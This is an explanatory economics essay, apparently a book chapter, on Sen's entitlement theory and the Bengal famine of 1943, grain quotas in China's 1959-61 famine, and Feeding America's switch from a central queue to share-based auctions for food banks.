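After the famine, the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis and his colleagues surveyed a fifth of the families in 386 villages. Between January 1943 and May 1944, 9.6% of fishing families and 4.6% of farm laborers' families became destitute, compared with 1.3% of peasant and sharecropper families. A smaller survey of five badly hit villages found that 40% of farm laborers' families had been wiped out, compared with 6% of peasant and sharecropper families. Sharecroppers were often no richer than laborers in a normal year, but they were paid in rice.

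### Endowments and the starvation set

The theory begins with a person's endowment, which is everything they own, including land, tools, savings and the ability to work. An exchange mapping E gives the person's entitlement E(x) for each endowment x, meaning the combinations of goods they could lawfully obtain with x.

Sen lists four main kinds of ownership claim in a market economy. People own what they grow or make with their own or hired resources, what they get by trading with a willing partner, their own labor and whatever it earns, and what others willingly transfer to them, such as an inheritance. A modern state adds pensions and unemployment pay. Sen leaves charity out of E(x) because nobody can claim it in advance.

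Let F be the set of all combinations of goods that contain enough food for this person. The starvation set S then consists of the endowments from which no such combination is within reach:

S = {x : E(x) ∩ F = ∅}

The symbols mean that E(x) and F have nothing in common. A person can end up in S by losing part of x, as a fisherman does when officials take his boat. A person can also end up there with x unchanged, because E has shifted. For somebody who has only one thing to sell, the arithmetic is simple:

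most food obtainable = quantity sold × its price ÷ price of food

In December 1941, one man's daily wage in Birbhum bought 5.4 pounds of rice, enough for a family that lived on that wage and needed 3 pounds a day. By May 1943 the wage bought only 1.3 pounds, which put the family in the starvation set even though what it owned had not changed.

The example of the two food banks shows both routes. When A has no tokens and gets nothing, it has lost its endowment. If A keeps its 100 tokens while B's holdings rise from 100 to 300, the price of cereal doubles and A can buy only about 4.4 loads instead of 8.75, which is roughly what war spending did to farm laborers.

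The word "lawfully" matters in the definition. Sen notes that some victims in 1943 died "in front of well-stocked food shops protected by the state." The police guarding those shops were enforcing the owners' legal entitlement to the food, which the victims lacked.

In rich countries, state transfers are the main protection for people without enough income, and they can fail even when the food supply has not fallen. The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) gives about 42 million people an average of around $190 a month each to buy groceries. Its funding lapsed in November 2025, during the longest government shutdown in US history, the only pause since the program began in 1964 (Texas Tribune, 2025). When the shutdown ended on November 12, about two thirds of the states had paid only part of the month's benefits or nothing, according to *As shutdown ends, states scramble to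 send SNAP benefits to millions* (Mulvihill and Lieb, 2025). The shops still had food, but one Arkansas family interviewed for the article relied on help from its temple, to which it had no entitlement.

### How much rice was there?

The official inquiry had blamed the famine mainly on a serious shortage of rice. Sen calls this kind of explanation "food availability decline," and his attempt to refute it for Bengal is the most disputed part of the book.

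Sen estimated each year's food supply by adding the winter crop from the previous December, the year's two smaller crops, and imports of rice and wheat. His total was about 8.3 million tons for 1941, when there was no famine, and about 9.2 million for 1943, 11% more. Supply in 1942 had been exceptionally high. Even after he assumed faster population growth than the census found and removed the extra grain that came only in the last months of 1943, supply per person in 1943 was still about 7% higher than in 1941. Nobody had data on rice left over from earlier years, so he compared two-year averages, and the average for 1942 and 1943 was the highest in his series.

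Using 1941 as the baseline makes the result look stronger, because 1941 was a poor year. Sen himself reports that the rice supply in 1943 was about 5% below the average of the previous five years.

The agricultural economist Peter Bowbrick disputed these estimates in 1986 and again in *Toxic famine research and how it suppresses its critics* (2020). He puts the crop of December 1942 about 40% below normal and says that the production statistics could be wrong by 50% in either direction. If so, the true figure behind the estimate of 9.2 million tons could be anywhere from 4.6 to 13.8 million, and the estimated gain of 11% over 1941 is well within the margin of error.

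Bowbrick also argues that if supply had not fallen, some groups must have eaten two to six times as much rice as usual, at several times the usual price, which he finds impossible. Increases that large would have been needed only if very few people ate more. If a sixth of the population lost half its rice, the other five sixths could have used it up by eating 10% more.

He suggests that Sen's failure to retract amounts to fraud, and he says that nobody has even tried to contest his refutation. But Sen answered him in *Reply* (1987), published in the journal *Food Policy*.

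The economist Mohiuddin Alamgir objected that many districts had far too little food between April and October 1943, whatever the annual total. Sen answered that rice had moved to Calcutta because people there had more purchasing power, a process his theory was meant to explain. He also thought that farmers and traders had held back much of the winter crop out of fear or in the hope of higher prices, which would explain how a moderate shortfall in the harvest became a severe shortage in the market.

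For months, officials in London, Delhi and Calcutta had insisted that there was enough food and that hoarders were to blame. If so, there should have been large hidden stocks, and the Bengal government searched for them. In June 1943, about 30,000 temporary workers helped village committees search the countryside. In August, 2,850 officers searched 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and Howrah. Ó Gráda reports that the rural search found a little over 300,000 tons, about 12 days' supply for the province, and that the government regarded almost none of it as surplus. In July, the authorities brought 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering, of which only 43 concerned rice.

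Villagers may have hidden grain from the searchers, as one minister claimed, but grain prices are evidence against large-scale hoarding. If merchants had held huge stocks, they would have rushed to sell when the good harvest of late 1943 came in, and the price should have crashed. Adjusted for inflation, it only returned to about its level of two years earlier.

Ó Gráda concludes that there was a real shortage but that nobody can now measure it. At the time, one leading merchant put the gap at a million tons, while a Bengal minister's February 1943 estimates of production (6.9 million tons) and need (9.3 million) implied a gap of 2.4 million. Ó Gráda thinks that Bengal could have coped with such a shortfall in peacetime, and he calls the famine "the product of wartime priorities."

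The size of the crop alone does not easily explain the deaths in his figures. The cyclone and the fungus did most of their damage in the west of the province, but nearly two thirds of the additional deaths between mid-1943 and mid-1944 were in the east. Across 24 districts, the percentage fall in the crop explained almost none of the difference in death rates. Districts with dense populations and low literacy suffered more. The east normally had to bring in rice from elsewhere, so it depended on trade and prices.

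### What survives a shortage

Much of Sen's account does not depend on the crop estimates, since the Birbhum wages come from log books and the occupations of the destitute come from surveys. His claim that Bengal had no remarkable overall shortage looks weak after the failed searches. It seems most likely that there was too little rice and that entitlements determined who went without it.

Osmani (1993), in *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*, reads Sen's mature theory as a method for studying any famine by asking whose entitlements collapsed and through which channel. Many readers took the theory as a hypothesis that people starve in modern famines because they lose purchasing power, not because food runs short. Osmani argues that it never needed this stronger claim. On his reading, the theory also covers a failed harvest, when farmers who eat their own crop grow less food, laborers lose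 work because there is less to harvest, and everyone who buys rice faces a higher price. Total food supply cannot explain a famine that happens without a shortage, or why a shortage kills fishermen and spares sharecroppers.

This defense makes the theory impossible to refute, because the theory then fits every famine. Bowbrick calls it unscientific for that reason, and Osmani agrees that "entitlement failure" comes close to being a definition of famine. Still, a definition can direct attention to the right things, such as the plight of barbers, which even an accurate estimate of the rice crop would not have revealed.

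The right kind of relief depends on the size of the shortage. Giving money to the poor lets them buy food if there is enough of it. If there isn't, the money mostly raises the price and shifts the hunger to other people, and the government must bring in grain or ration what there is. Bowbrick's most serious charge is that Bengal's rulers acted on something like Sen's diagnosis in 1943 and wasted months pursuing hoarders when the province needed imports.

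Daoud (2017), in *Synthesizing the Malthusian and Senian approaches on scarcity*, tries to settle the dispute by treating the food available, the food required and people's entitlements as separate causes, which can act alone or together in seven combinations. All three were probably present in Bengal, where an army and, on Bowbrick's figure, perhaps 300,000 refugees from Burma added to the food required.

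Sen listed several things his theory leaves out. Property rights can be vague, especially where custom matters more than written law. Looters take food without being entitled to it. Some people eat less than they could afford, out of habit or ignorance, and epidemics also kill people who have enough to eat. Politics is a larger omission. Daoud, citing the famine scholar Stephen Devereux, notes that powerful groups may create scarcity on purpose. Politics matters even if nobody intended the Bengal famine, because the war cabinet's refusal to provide ships appears in Sen's framework only as a higher price of rice.

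### What an optimizer can miss

Bengal harvested the largest rice crop in its history at the end of 1943, while farm laborers were still dying. A planner maximizing total output would have counted this as a record year. Total output is the same however people divide it, so maximizing it does not favor a division in which everyone eats.

Scoring plans by what people would pay for the food can be worse. Suppose three kilos of rice must be divided between a clerk and a laborer. The clerk would pay 10 rupees for a first kilo, 6 for a second and 4 for a third. The laborer has only 3 rupees and would spend them all on one kilo. Giving everything to the clerk scores 20 and giving one kilo to the laborer scores 19, so the highest-scoring plan leaves the laborer with nothing. This happens with accurate data and correct arithmetic. If the clerk would pay less than 3 rupees for a fourth kilo, the shadow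 price of rice is 3 rupees, even though the next kilo might keep the laborer alive.

An AI system that learned demand from sales records would have this problem without anyone choosing it. In the records, a family that stops buying rice because it has no money looks the same as a family that wants less rice. Better data would help. In Birbhum, a day's wage bought less than half as much rice by November 1942 as it had before, six months before it reached its lowest point. A system that compared wages with food prices in every district could have raised an alarm that winter.

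The planner could also require that everyone get some minimum. In the example, this gives the laborer a kilo and lowers the total from 20 to 19, and any solver can handle it. Whether Bengal could have met such a requirement depends on the disputed supply figures. Ó Gráda calculates that 9 million tons came to about a pound of rice a day for each person, barely enough to live on. With only 6.9 million tons, equal shares would have come to about three quarters of a pound. A solver required to give everyone a pound would then report that no plan is possible, and somebody would have to find more grain or decide who should go short.

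In September 1943 the war cabinet, which had Amery's warnings about Bengal, ranked military shipping above grain. A computer given the same ranking would have reached a similar answer faster. It might also have found a better shipping schedule that freed a few vessels for wheat, so the villagers could have eaten without any change in the ranking.

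## China's famine of 1959 to 1961: fixed grain quotas under a central plan

The people who starved in Bengal lacked the money to buy rice, but in China sixteen years later, villagers could not legally buy grain at any price, because the state had closed the grain markets and decided how much each village kept. The famine killed between 16.5 and 45 million people from 1959 to 1961, most of them in the countryside. It came during the Great Leap Forward, a campaign that Mao Zedong, chairman of the ruling Communist Party, launched in 1958 to industrialize China rapidly.

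### How the state took the grain

From 1953 the state was the only legal buyer and seller of grain. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, describe how peasants kept some of the harvest for food, seed and animals and sold the rest at a price the state set. Officials sent this grain to the cities and to provinces that ran short, exported some to pay for machinery, put some into reserve, and sold some back to villages in trouble.

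By the end of the 1950s villagers had almost no grain of their own. Communes controlled the land, stored the harvest in common depots, fed people in communal kitchens and paid no wages. Militiamen stopped most of the starving villagers who tried to reach the cities, according to *Tombstone*, a London Review of Books review of a book on the famine. In terms of Sen's entitlement theory, a family was entitled to whatever its communal kitchen served.

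Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, reconstruct how the government set its quotas. At the start of each year it fixed a target for every province, which provincial leaders divided among prefectures, and prefectures among counties. Collectors came after the autumn harvest, in October and November. Beijing often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so planners relied on figures that were at least two years old. Meng and colleagues approximate the planners' forecast with this formula:

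expected harvest = harvest two years ago × (1 + recent yearly growth)²

If a region had grown 277 kg of grain per person two years earlier and its harvests had been rising by 4% a year, the planners expected 300 kg for the current year. The quota was the expected harvest minus what villagers were supposed to keep, and it stayed the same even if the harvest was poor.

The quotas were rigid to discourage false reporting. Villagers and local officials often understated their harvests, partly to keep future targets low, as Soviet managers did because of the ratchet effect. A quota that did not depend on the current year's reported harvest gave them no reason to misreport it.

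### A harvest 15% short

Suppose planners expect two farming regions with equal populations to harvest 300 and 400 kg of grain per person. They want everyone to keep 200 kg, or about 1,965 calories a day, so they set quotas of 100 and 200 kg per person. Then both harvests come in 15% short, at 255 and 340 kg. The collectors still take the full quotas, which leaves 155 kg per person in the first region and 140 kg in the second, so the more productive region has less to eat.

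This happens because a 15% loss is 45 kg per person in the first region and 60 kg in the second, and a fixed quota makes the people who grew the grain bear all of it. Two other rules would have divided the loss differently.

| Rule | Kept per person, region expecting 300 kg | Kept per person, region expecting 400 kg | State collects from one person in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas | 155 | 140 | 300 |
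| Fixed shares of the actual harvest (a third and a half) | 170 | 170 | 255 |
| Quotas cut by the shortfall | 200 | 200 | 195 |

Cutting the quotas by the full shortfall protects the villages completely, but the state then collects 35% less grain when the harvest is only 15% short, and the cities, exports or reserves have to absorb the loss. Both alternatives also require an accurate harvest figure within weeks and reward villagers for understating it.

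A cautious planner could do without the figure by taking less every year. If the quotas were meant to leave everyone 260 kg, they would be 40 and 140 kg, and the same bad harvest would leave 215 and 200 kg. The state would then collect 40% less, in good years as well as bad. China did something like this after the famine, keeping the quota system but lowering the share of the harvest it took to about 10% by 1965.

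### Who had food and who died

Meng and colleagues concluded that the villages as a whole had enough food in 1959 to prevent mass death, so it must have been distributed very unevenly. They used official figures, corrected after Mao's death, for 19 provinces where about 87% of the famine's deaths occurred. Grain output there fell from 142 million tons in 1958 to 123 million in 1959, while the share the state took rose from 19% to 24%. That still left 237 kg for each rural person, or 2,329 calories a day. They estimated that people needed an average of 1,871 calories a day for heavy labor and healthy child growth, and 804 to stay alive.

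The lower benchmark is hard to accept because it assumes that a grown man can survive on 900 calories a day, less than his body burns at rest. The average of 2,329 calories also counts seed and animal feed as food. But it is about a quarter above even the higher benchmark, so the conclusion has some room for error.

They then compared deaths in each province with the grain it had grown the year before. They estimated harvests from rainfall, temperature, suitability for grain, land area and rural population, based on how these factors related to harvests in other years, because officials had falsified harvest reports during the Great Leap Forward. In normal times, a province's deaths were unrelated to its grain per person. After the harvests of 1958 to 1960, 1% more grain per person went with about 0.14% more deaths. In a market famine of the kind Sen described, deaths should instead be higher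 where harvests were poor, because people there would have the least food and the least income to buy it.

Survivor counts from the 1990 census provide another check, since the mortality figures might also be false. Counties with good natural conditions for grain had unusually few people born around the famine years. This pattern held among counties within the same province, so it is unlikely to come from one or two badly run provinces.

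They calculated how far each province's harvest fell short of the planners' forecast, and how deaths rose with that gap. Their model predicts that famine deaths would have been about 43% lower if no province had had a gap. The figure drops to 32% when they control for how zealously each province pursued the Leap, and returns to 43% when they also allow for differences between years. They attribute 32% to 43% of the deaths to the quota rule. They call the calculation crude, and it leaves out the grain the cities would have lost. It also cannot separate the harm from taking too much grain from the harm of sending it back too late.

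*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2010), an earlier draft, made a weaker comparison. It found that the whole 1959 harvest of 27 provinces was about three times what their people needed to survive. But the state had taken a good part of that harvest, so the 2015 version counts only the grain that stayed in the countryside. The draft also reported that more grain normally went with fewer deaths and that this pattern reversed in 1959. The 2015 version finds no clear relationship in normal years.

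The draft includes a model, dropped in 2015, that compares quotas with a fixed price at which the state buys whatever farmers choose to sell. Under the fixed price, farmers sell less after a bad harvest, so the cities bear the whole shock. In the model, quotas save more lives when most people live in the countryside, because many people then share the loss. Fixed prices do better when harvest losses differ greatly by region. China had a large rural majority and very unequal harvest losses across regions, so the model does not clearly favor either policy.

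### Harvests that did not exist

The quota rule would have caused trouble even with honest reports, but in 1958 harvest reports became wildly exaggerated. On June 8 a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat harvest of 15 tons a hectare. By late September a claim from Qinghai had reached 64 tons. The highest claim for rice, from Guangdong, was about 450 tons a hectare, more than 60 times what Chinese farmers get today.

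Fan and colleagues found that all 22 provinces in their data overstated their 1958 grain output to the central government. Jilin exaggerated least, by 13%, and Shandong most, by 308%. The leadership suspected some exaggeration but corrected for far too little of it. In November the vice premier in charge of agriculture told Mao that the harvest was about 425 million tons, and 375 million at worst, when it was actually about 200 million.

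Officials had strong reasons to exaggerate. Mao promoted enthusiasts for the Leap and removed doubters, including the leader of Henan. According to the draft by Meng and colleagues, as many as 700,000 educated officials were purged in 1957. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) compares officials just above and below the line between full and alternate members of the Party's Central Committee. The amount of grain they collected differed sharply at that line, which suggests that hopes of promotion affected how much they took. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen 2011) attributes about 16% of the deaths to political radicalism. This widely cited estimate is less reliable, because the journal has since published an expression of concern about errors in the article, and the original data are unavailable.

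Beijing demanded unrealistic grain yields from most counties, with targets that depended on a county's location. Liu and Zhou (2019), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, compared counties on either side of the boundaries between target zones and found that higher targets led to more excessive grain collection and more severe famine.

False reports and fixed quotas made each other worse. Suppose officials in the more productive region of the example forecast 440 kg per person instead of 400. The quota rises to 240 kg, and after the bad harvest people are left with 100 kg, or about 980 calories a day. The planners also acted on the imaginary surplus by sowing less grain and exporting more. Mao proposed resting some of the soil, and the area sown with grain fell by about 10% in 1959. Net grain exports rose to 4.16 million tons that year, a record for the period, and stayed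 near 2.7 million in 1960. At 190 kg per person, enough for heavy labor, the exports of those two years would have fed 36 million people for a year. Kasahara and Li (2017) estimate that grain exports caused about 12% of the excess deaths in 1960.

### Whether better information would have been enough

Fan and colleagues think that the central government did not know about the famine for most of two years. They dispute that the quota system was inherently rigid, since in other years collections fell where harvests fell. After the floods of 1954, for example, the state took 1.5 million tons from Hubei province instead of 1.95 million and sent grain in. This adjustment stopped only in 1959 and 1960. Meng and colleagues had already noted that the 1954 relief was not in proportion to the losses, but the Hubei figures show that planners could respond to a disaster they knew about.

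Fan and colleagues compared two flows of grain to find out which leaders knew about the famine. The central government decided how much grain left each province, while from 1958 provincial leaders decided how much to sell back to their own villages. In 1959, provinces with worse famine were already selling more grain back to villages, but the central government did not reduce the amounts it took from them until 1961. Fan and colleagues infer that provincial leaders knew and central leaders did not. The same pattern would appear if central leaders had known and put other goals first, so the inference depends on the paper's argument that Mao could not politically risk letting his rural supporters starve.

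If they are right, an accurate harvest estimate could have saved many people. Collectors took the 1959 grain in October and November, and deaths peaked in the first months of 1960, so planners had several weeks to cut the quotas or send grain back. State granaries held 16.5 million tons in 1960. Today, satellite images can give a rough harvest estimate without relying on officials' reports. A forecasting system trained on the official figures, however, would have predicted enormous harvests. Replanning would have been easy, since lowering each quota by the local shortfall takes one subtraction per county.

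The events of 1961 support this view. In October 1960 Mao learned of mass starvation in Xinyang, a district of Henan where at least a million people had died. He sent his bodyguards to their home villages to report what they saw. The government then collected less grain, imported 5.8 million tons and sent urban workers back to the fields. Estimated deaths fell from about 10 million in 1960 to 2 million in 1961.

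The leadership had given up information that it could easily have had. It had banned grain markets, where rising prices would have signaled a shortage. The head of the national statistics bureau advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders and to keep the real figures in case the central government asked for them. When a few local officials reported shortages in 1959, the central government told them to find their own solutions, and months later they replied that the problem was under control.

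At a Party meeting at Lushan in July 1959, the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the Leap and its inflated harvest claims, and Mao had him purged. According to *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), in late 1958 Mao had already condemned practices that had led to starvation and deaths, and had recognized that political pressure on officials was a major cause. After Lushan he revived the Leap with a harsh new campaign against its critics.

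Better measurement would probably have shortened the famine, because the government acted once its leaders accepted the facts. A satellite estimate would have been much less likely to change the quotas in the autumn of 1959. Somebody would have had to present it to Mao a few weeks after Peng's dismissal, and acting on it would have meant less grain for the cities and for exports, which paid for the industrial program he cared about most.

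### Sen on elections and a free press

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen argued that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy, and he contrasted China with India, which had no famine on a comparable scale after independence in 1947. He thought famines were fairly cheap to prevent because they rarely threaten more than a tenth of the population, and a government can protect those people by hiring them on public works. Rulers never go hungry themselves, so in his view they fail to do this without political pressure. Where there are elections and opposition parties, rulers risk losing power if people starve, and newspaper reports give them early warning. Sen also cited Mao's admission to Party officials in 1962 that without democracy the leadership could not know what was happening below.

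Critics cite as counterexamples the deaths from hunger under elected governments in the Indian state of Bihar during the drought of 1966 and 1967, in Malawi in 2002 and in Niger in 2005. Sen's defenders answer that these crises killed far fewer people than China's, or that the newer democracies did not function well. The second answer is risky, because if every famine is proof that a democracy was not functioning, the claim cannot be disproved.

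Chronic hunger is a more serious limit, as Sen himself stressed. He and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that every eight years or so, more people died in India because of its higher ordinary death rate than had died in China's famine. A free press reports a sudden disaster more readily than the slow effects of poor diets and a lack of clinics, and voters who eat well may not punish a government for those effects.

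China is also a counterexample to the idea that only democracy can end famine. It has had no famine since 1961, despite having no competitive national elections or free press, and even though grain output per person sometimes dropped by 5% to 10%. Meng and colleagues suggest that the lower quotas may help explain this. Sen's argument allows for a government that learns from a catastrophe, but it raises the question of what would have made China's act sooner. In 1959 villagers could not vote their leaders out or publish the real harvest, and militiamen on the roads intercepted most of those who tried to leave.

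## Feeding America: from central assignment of food to bidding

Feeding America, a US charity, plans on a much smaller scale than Soviet and Chinese planners did. Unlike them, it cannot seize goods or punish people for reporting bad news. It passes donated food to about 200 regional food banks, which supply pantries and soup kitchens. Until 2005, the charity used a formula to decide which food bank to offer each truckload. Since then, the food banks have bid for the loads in an artificial currency called shares.

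### The queue

*How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast 2017) describes the central assignment system and the bidding system that replaced it. Canice Prendergast, a University of Chicago economist, helped design the bidding system. The assignment system dated from the late 1980s and handled 200 to 220 million pounds of food a year from 2000 to 2004.

Feeding America's central assignment began with a need score called the Goal Factor, roughly the number of poor people in a food bank's area compared with the national average. Staff used this score and the total supply to work out how many pounds each food bank should get, then ranked the food banks by how far each had fallen behind that amount. If two food banks were each due 2 million pounds, one that had received 1.5 million ranked ahead of one that had received 1.7 million.

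When a donor offered a load, staff called or emailed the food bank at the top of the list, which had four to six hours to answer. If it refused, staff tried the next one. A food bank that accepted had to collect the food from the donor at its own expense. Donors wanted their warehouses cleared, so staff offered a load to only about ten food banks before it went back to the donor, according to *Choice by Design*, a study of the system by Altmann, an economist at Queen Mary University of London. Except for fresh produce, refused food also counted as food received, so a food bank lost its place on the list even if it had no use for the load.

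The queue met its own objective almost perfectly. A food bank with a 1% higher Goal Factor received 1.01% more pounds. But a pound of potato chips counted the same as a pound of peanut butter, and the charity supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food. It knew little about the rest, which came from local shops, farms and factories. The Idaho Food Bank, for example, kept being offered potatoes when its warehouse was already full of them.

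Staff could sometimes see that an offer was pointless. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2016) gives the example of a load of tinned fruit that becomes available in North Carolina when a California food bank is first in the queue. Staff usually made such offers anyway, because departing from the rules would have looked like favoritism. The food banks considered the queue fair, partly because it was transparent.

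### Bidding with shares

In 2004 a group of food bank directors, charity staff and four Chicago academics began to look for a replacement for central assignment. Selling the food for dollars would have shown which food banks wanted what, but those with the best fund-raisers would have outbid the others, and the poorest areas often have the least money to raise. One director in the group, John Arnold, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." The group decided to use prices but let the charity set how much each food bank could spend, based on need. In Sen's terms, the charity would set the endowments and leave the exchange to the food banks.

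The Choice System went live on July 1, 2005. On a typical weekday, its website lists about 50 truckloads of 25,000 to 30,000 pounds each. Food banks enter sealed bids in shares, and bidding closes at noon and at 4 p.m. The highest bidder gets the load and pays its bid. At midnight, the system returns all the shares spent that day to the food banks in proportion to their Goal Factors. If the day's winning bids total 10,000 shares, a food bank with 2% of the total need gets 200 shares. Its balance falls by 300 if it spent 500 that day, and rises by 200 if it bought nothing.

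Shares have no other use, and nobody can exchange them for dollars. To keep prices steady, the charity increases the number of shares in proportion to the supply of food. It stops giving shares to any food bank that has saved 200,000 shares.

Many of the other rules protect small food banks. Sealed bids prevent a large food bank with a full-time bidder from outbidding others at the last second. Two or more food banks can bid jointly and split a truck. Food banks with a Goal Factor below the median can borrow shares without interest to bid on expensive loads, and repay with at least half of their nightly allotment. Any food bank can ask the charity's staff to bid on its behalf.

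Prices can also be negative, down to −2,000 shares. A food bank that accepts an unpopular load at a negative price gains shares, which replaced the old system's practice of pressuring food banks to take such loads. Food banks can also sell food from their own warehouses and keep the shares, minus a 10% tax. A Fairness and Equity Committee of three food bank directors can hear appeals, for example after a factory closure, and raise a food bank's Goal Factor by up to 50% for as long as three years.

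The food banks practiced on a trial version for three months, and their vote in favor was overwhelming.

### What the food banks bought

Prices soon differed widely between foods. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. The gap was far larger than in supermarkets because most food banks already had plenty of produce from local donors, so another pound was worth almost nothing to them. The auction prices therefore resemble the shadow prices of a planner who knew every food bank's stock. They also help explain how auctions for a small part of the food supply could improve the whole supply, since each food bank could buy what its local donors did not provide.

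Once they could bid, food banks chose different mixes of food. On average, each won about 1.9 million pounds of cheaper food and 570,000 pounds of more expensive food a year, roughly the mix that the old queue would have sent to everyone. Prendergast calls food banks that bought mostly cheap goods "food poor" and those that bought mostly expensive ones "food rich." The food poor got 66% more of the cheap food and 10% more of the expensive food than they would have under the queue. They could get more of both because the food rich left many of their shares unspent, which kept prices down. The labels are based on purchases, so they are only a guess about what was on the shelves.

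Much of the sorting was temporary, so no fixed formula could have followed it. A food bank might want cereal in March and potatoes in May, and food banks' purchases differed from one another far more over two-month periods than over five years.

The published version of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Small food banks got 72% more pounds per client than large ones, and shorter trips saved another $16 million a year.

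Donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds. The increase began within months of the launch, which is consistent with the auctions causing it, and the new resale rule alone added about 12 million pounds a year. But Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans two months after the launch and may have prompted donations unrelated to the auctions, so comparing the years before and after cannot separate the two effects.

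### Where the gain came from

Altmann studied which features of the Choice System mattered. The data cover 26,617 auctions among 165 food banks from January 2014 to October 2017, including the losing bids. They don't include each food bank's stock, so Altmann inferred it from bidding behavior. After a food bank wins a load of one type, its chance of bidding on the same type falls by 35%, then recovers as the food bank gives the food away. A slow recovery suggests that local donors keep it well stocked with that type. Food banks also bid on a smaller fraction of the dried food when many loads are on offer, which shows how much storage they have.

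Altmann estimated values and storage costs separately for each of the 90 food banks that won at least 50 loads, then simulated how they would have fared under other rules. The table gives the benefit under each rule as the tons of food a day that would be worth as much under the Choice System, with extra weight for needier areas. Zero is the benefit when the charity delivers nothing.

| Rule | Benefit (tons a day) | Food placed (tons a day) |
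|---|---|---|
| Old queue, ten offers per load | 215 | 227 |
| Queue with no limit on offers | 232 | 303 |
| Auctions, one load at a time | 270 | 295 |
| Choice System, the day's loads together | 320 | 300 |
| Offer to the nearest food bank only | 64 | 62 |
| Random delivery, almost no right to refuse | −383 | 320 |

The move from the queue to the Choice System was worth 105 tons a day, or 32.7% of the 320 tons that the auctions handle. On average across the simulations, 87.9% of food banks did better under the Choice System. Those that did worse tended to be in less needy areas and had done well under the queue by accepting food that others turned down.

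Letting every food bank see every load accounts for 16% of the gain. It places far more food but adds little benefit, because food banks that don't know when the next offer will come accept loads they hardly need. In the simulated queue, food banks were about three times as likely to accept a load as under the Choice System. Letting food banks bid to show how much they want each load accounts for another 36% of the gain.

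The largest part, 48%, comes from allocating loads in batches. Suppose a food bank has freezer space for one more load. If offers come one at a time, it may take frozen peas in the morning and have no room for chicken in the afternoon. If it sees both at once, it can bid on the chicken and leave the peas to another food bank.

These percentages are imprecise. The range for batching is 16 to 83 tons, and for signaling it is 4 to 66 tons. Altmann also had to leave out fresh produce, which the charity stopped allocating centrally partway through the period. But the result in the bottom row of the table is hard to dismiss. When food banks had to take almost anything the charity sent, the cost of storing useless food exceeded the benefit of the useful food. In 99.5% of the simulations, every food bank would have been better off if the charity had delivered nothing.

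### Does the result vindicate Hayek?

Prendergast asks readers to view the experience "not as a victory for markets per se," though many writers have treated it as one. A commentary published by FEE, a US free-market foundation, recommends teaching his work alongside Hayek's essay on knowledge. The Week drew the same lesson in its headline, *What happens when America's Soviet-style food banks embrace free-market economics?*

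Hayek's defenders have a strong case about the queue, which failed because the charity did not know what was in the food banks' warehouses. The arithmetic was simple and the staff meant well. A faster computer would only have made the same bad assignments sooner, such as sending potatoes to Idaho. A better formula would not have helped much either. Prendergast tested whether the Goal Factor could predict which food banks wanted expensive food, and found that it accounted for only about a third of the lasting differences between them.

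Feeding America's bidding system is closer to Lange's scheme for a socialist economy with prices than to a free market. The charity decides how many shares each food bank has to spend, and each night it takes back the spent shares and redistributes them by need. Nobody owns the food before the auction, and nobody makes a profit.

On Altmann's figures, 64% of the gain in the simulations came from two changes that do not obviously require a market. A planner could easily send every offer to all food banks at once, and could also collect a day's loads and allocate them together, a problem that optimization software solves well. But in the simulation, the benefit of batching went to bidders who knew what was on their own shelves. Altmann did not simulate batches without bids, because computing how food banks would behave was too hard. A planner who knew only the average needs of food banks could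 batch the loads and gain nothing, as happened with the two food banks whose cereal and potatoes scored the same wherever they went.

A planner might be able to learn what the bidders know. Altmann finds that changes in stocks explain 93% of the variation in bidding that is left over after permanent differences between food banks and features of the loads. Warehouse software already counts stocks, so they are not tacit knowledge. Permanent differences are also easier to learn than they were in 2004, because a forecasting system could study years of past bids. However, that system would depend on the auctions for its training data, and some auctions would have to continue so that it could detect changes in tastes.

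The 93% figure is uncertain because Altmann did not observe the stocks. The model counts as stock anything that lowers a food bank's bids on one type of food for a while, so it would treat a broken freezer or a missing truck the same way as a full shelf. Perfect inventory data might therefore explain less than 93%. A planner would also need to know what is about to arrive, such as a delivery that a local grocer has promised by phone.

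The other difficulty is that if the planner sent cereal wherever stocks were lowest, a food bank could get more by understating its stocks, without giving anything up. In an auction, a food bank that exaggerates its need has to spend shares on cereal that it could have spent on pasta. Still, an inspector can count boxes in a warehouse, so this kind of lie is much easier to catch than a Soviet factory hiding its unused capacity.

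The food banks' record gives some reason to expect them to be honest. Any of them could have asked the Fairness and Equity Committee for more shares, but by the end of 2011 none had, so the committee had never met. The food banks may have been showing restraint, or they may just have been content with their shares. At least one may have asked later, since Altmann found a food bank in an area with few grocery stores spending more shares than its formula allowed.

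The design group considered giving fewer shares to food banks with rich local donors but could not agree on a statistical measure. Directors kept citing exceptions, such as a food bank that was close to a big distributor and got nothing from it. The group settled for the 10% tax on resold food, since a food bank that sells food probably has enough. A planner with more data might have found a better measure, but the directors would still have had to accept it.

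### Token markets and Zhou's theorem

The economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser worked out the theory of markets with artificial money in 1979 for cases where each person must get exactly one item, such as a job or a room. Everyone receives the same number of tokens and uses them to buy chances of getting each item. *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets* (2020) explains that there are always prices at which the chances people want to buy match the chances available. A lottery based on those chances then decides who gets which item.

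For example, food banks C, D and E must each take one of three loads. Cereal is worth 10 to each and potatoes are worth nothing. Pasta is worth 8 to C, but only 2 to D and E. The simplest fair method is to draw lots and let them choose in turn. They all prefer cereal, then pasta, so each has a one-in-three chance of getting each load. The average value is 6 for C and 4 each for D and E.

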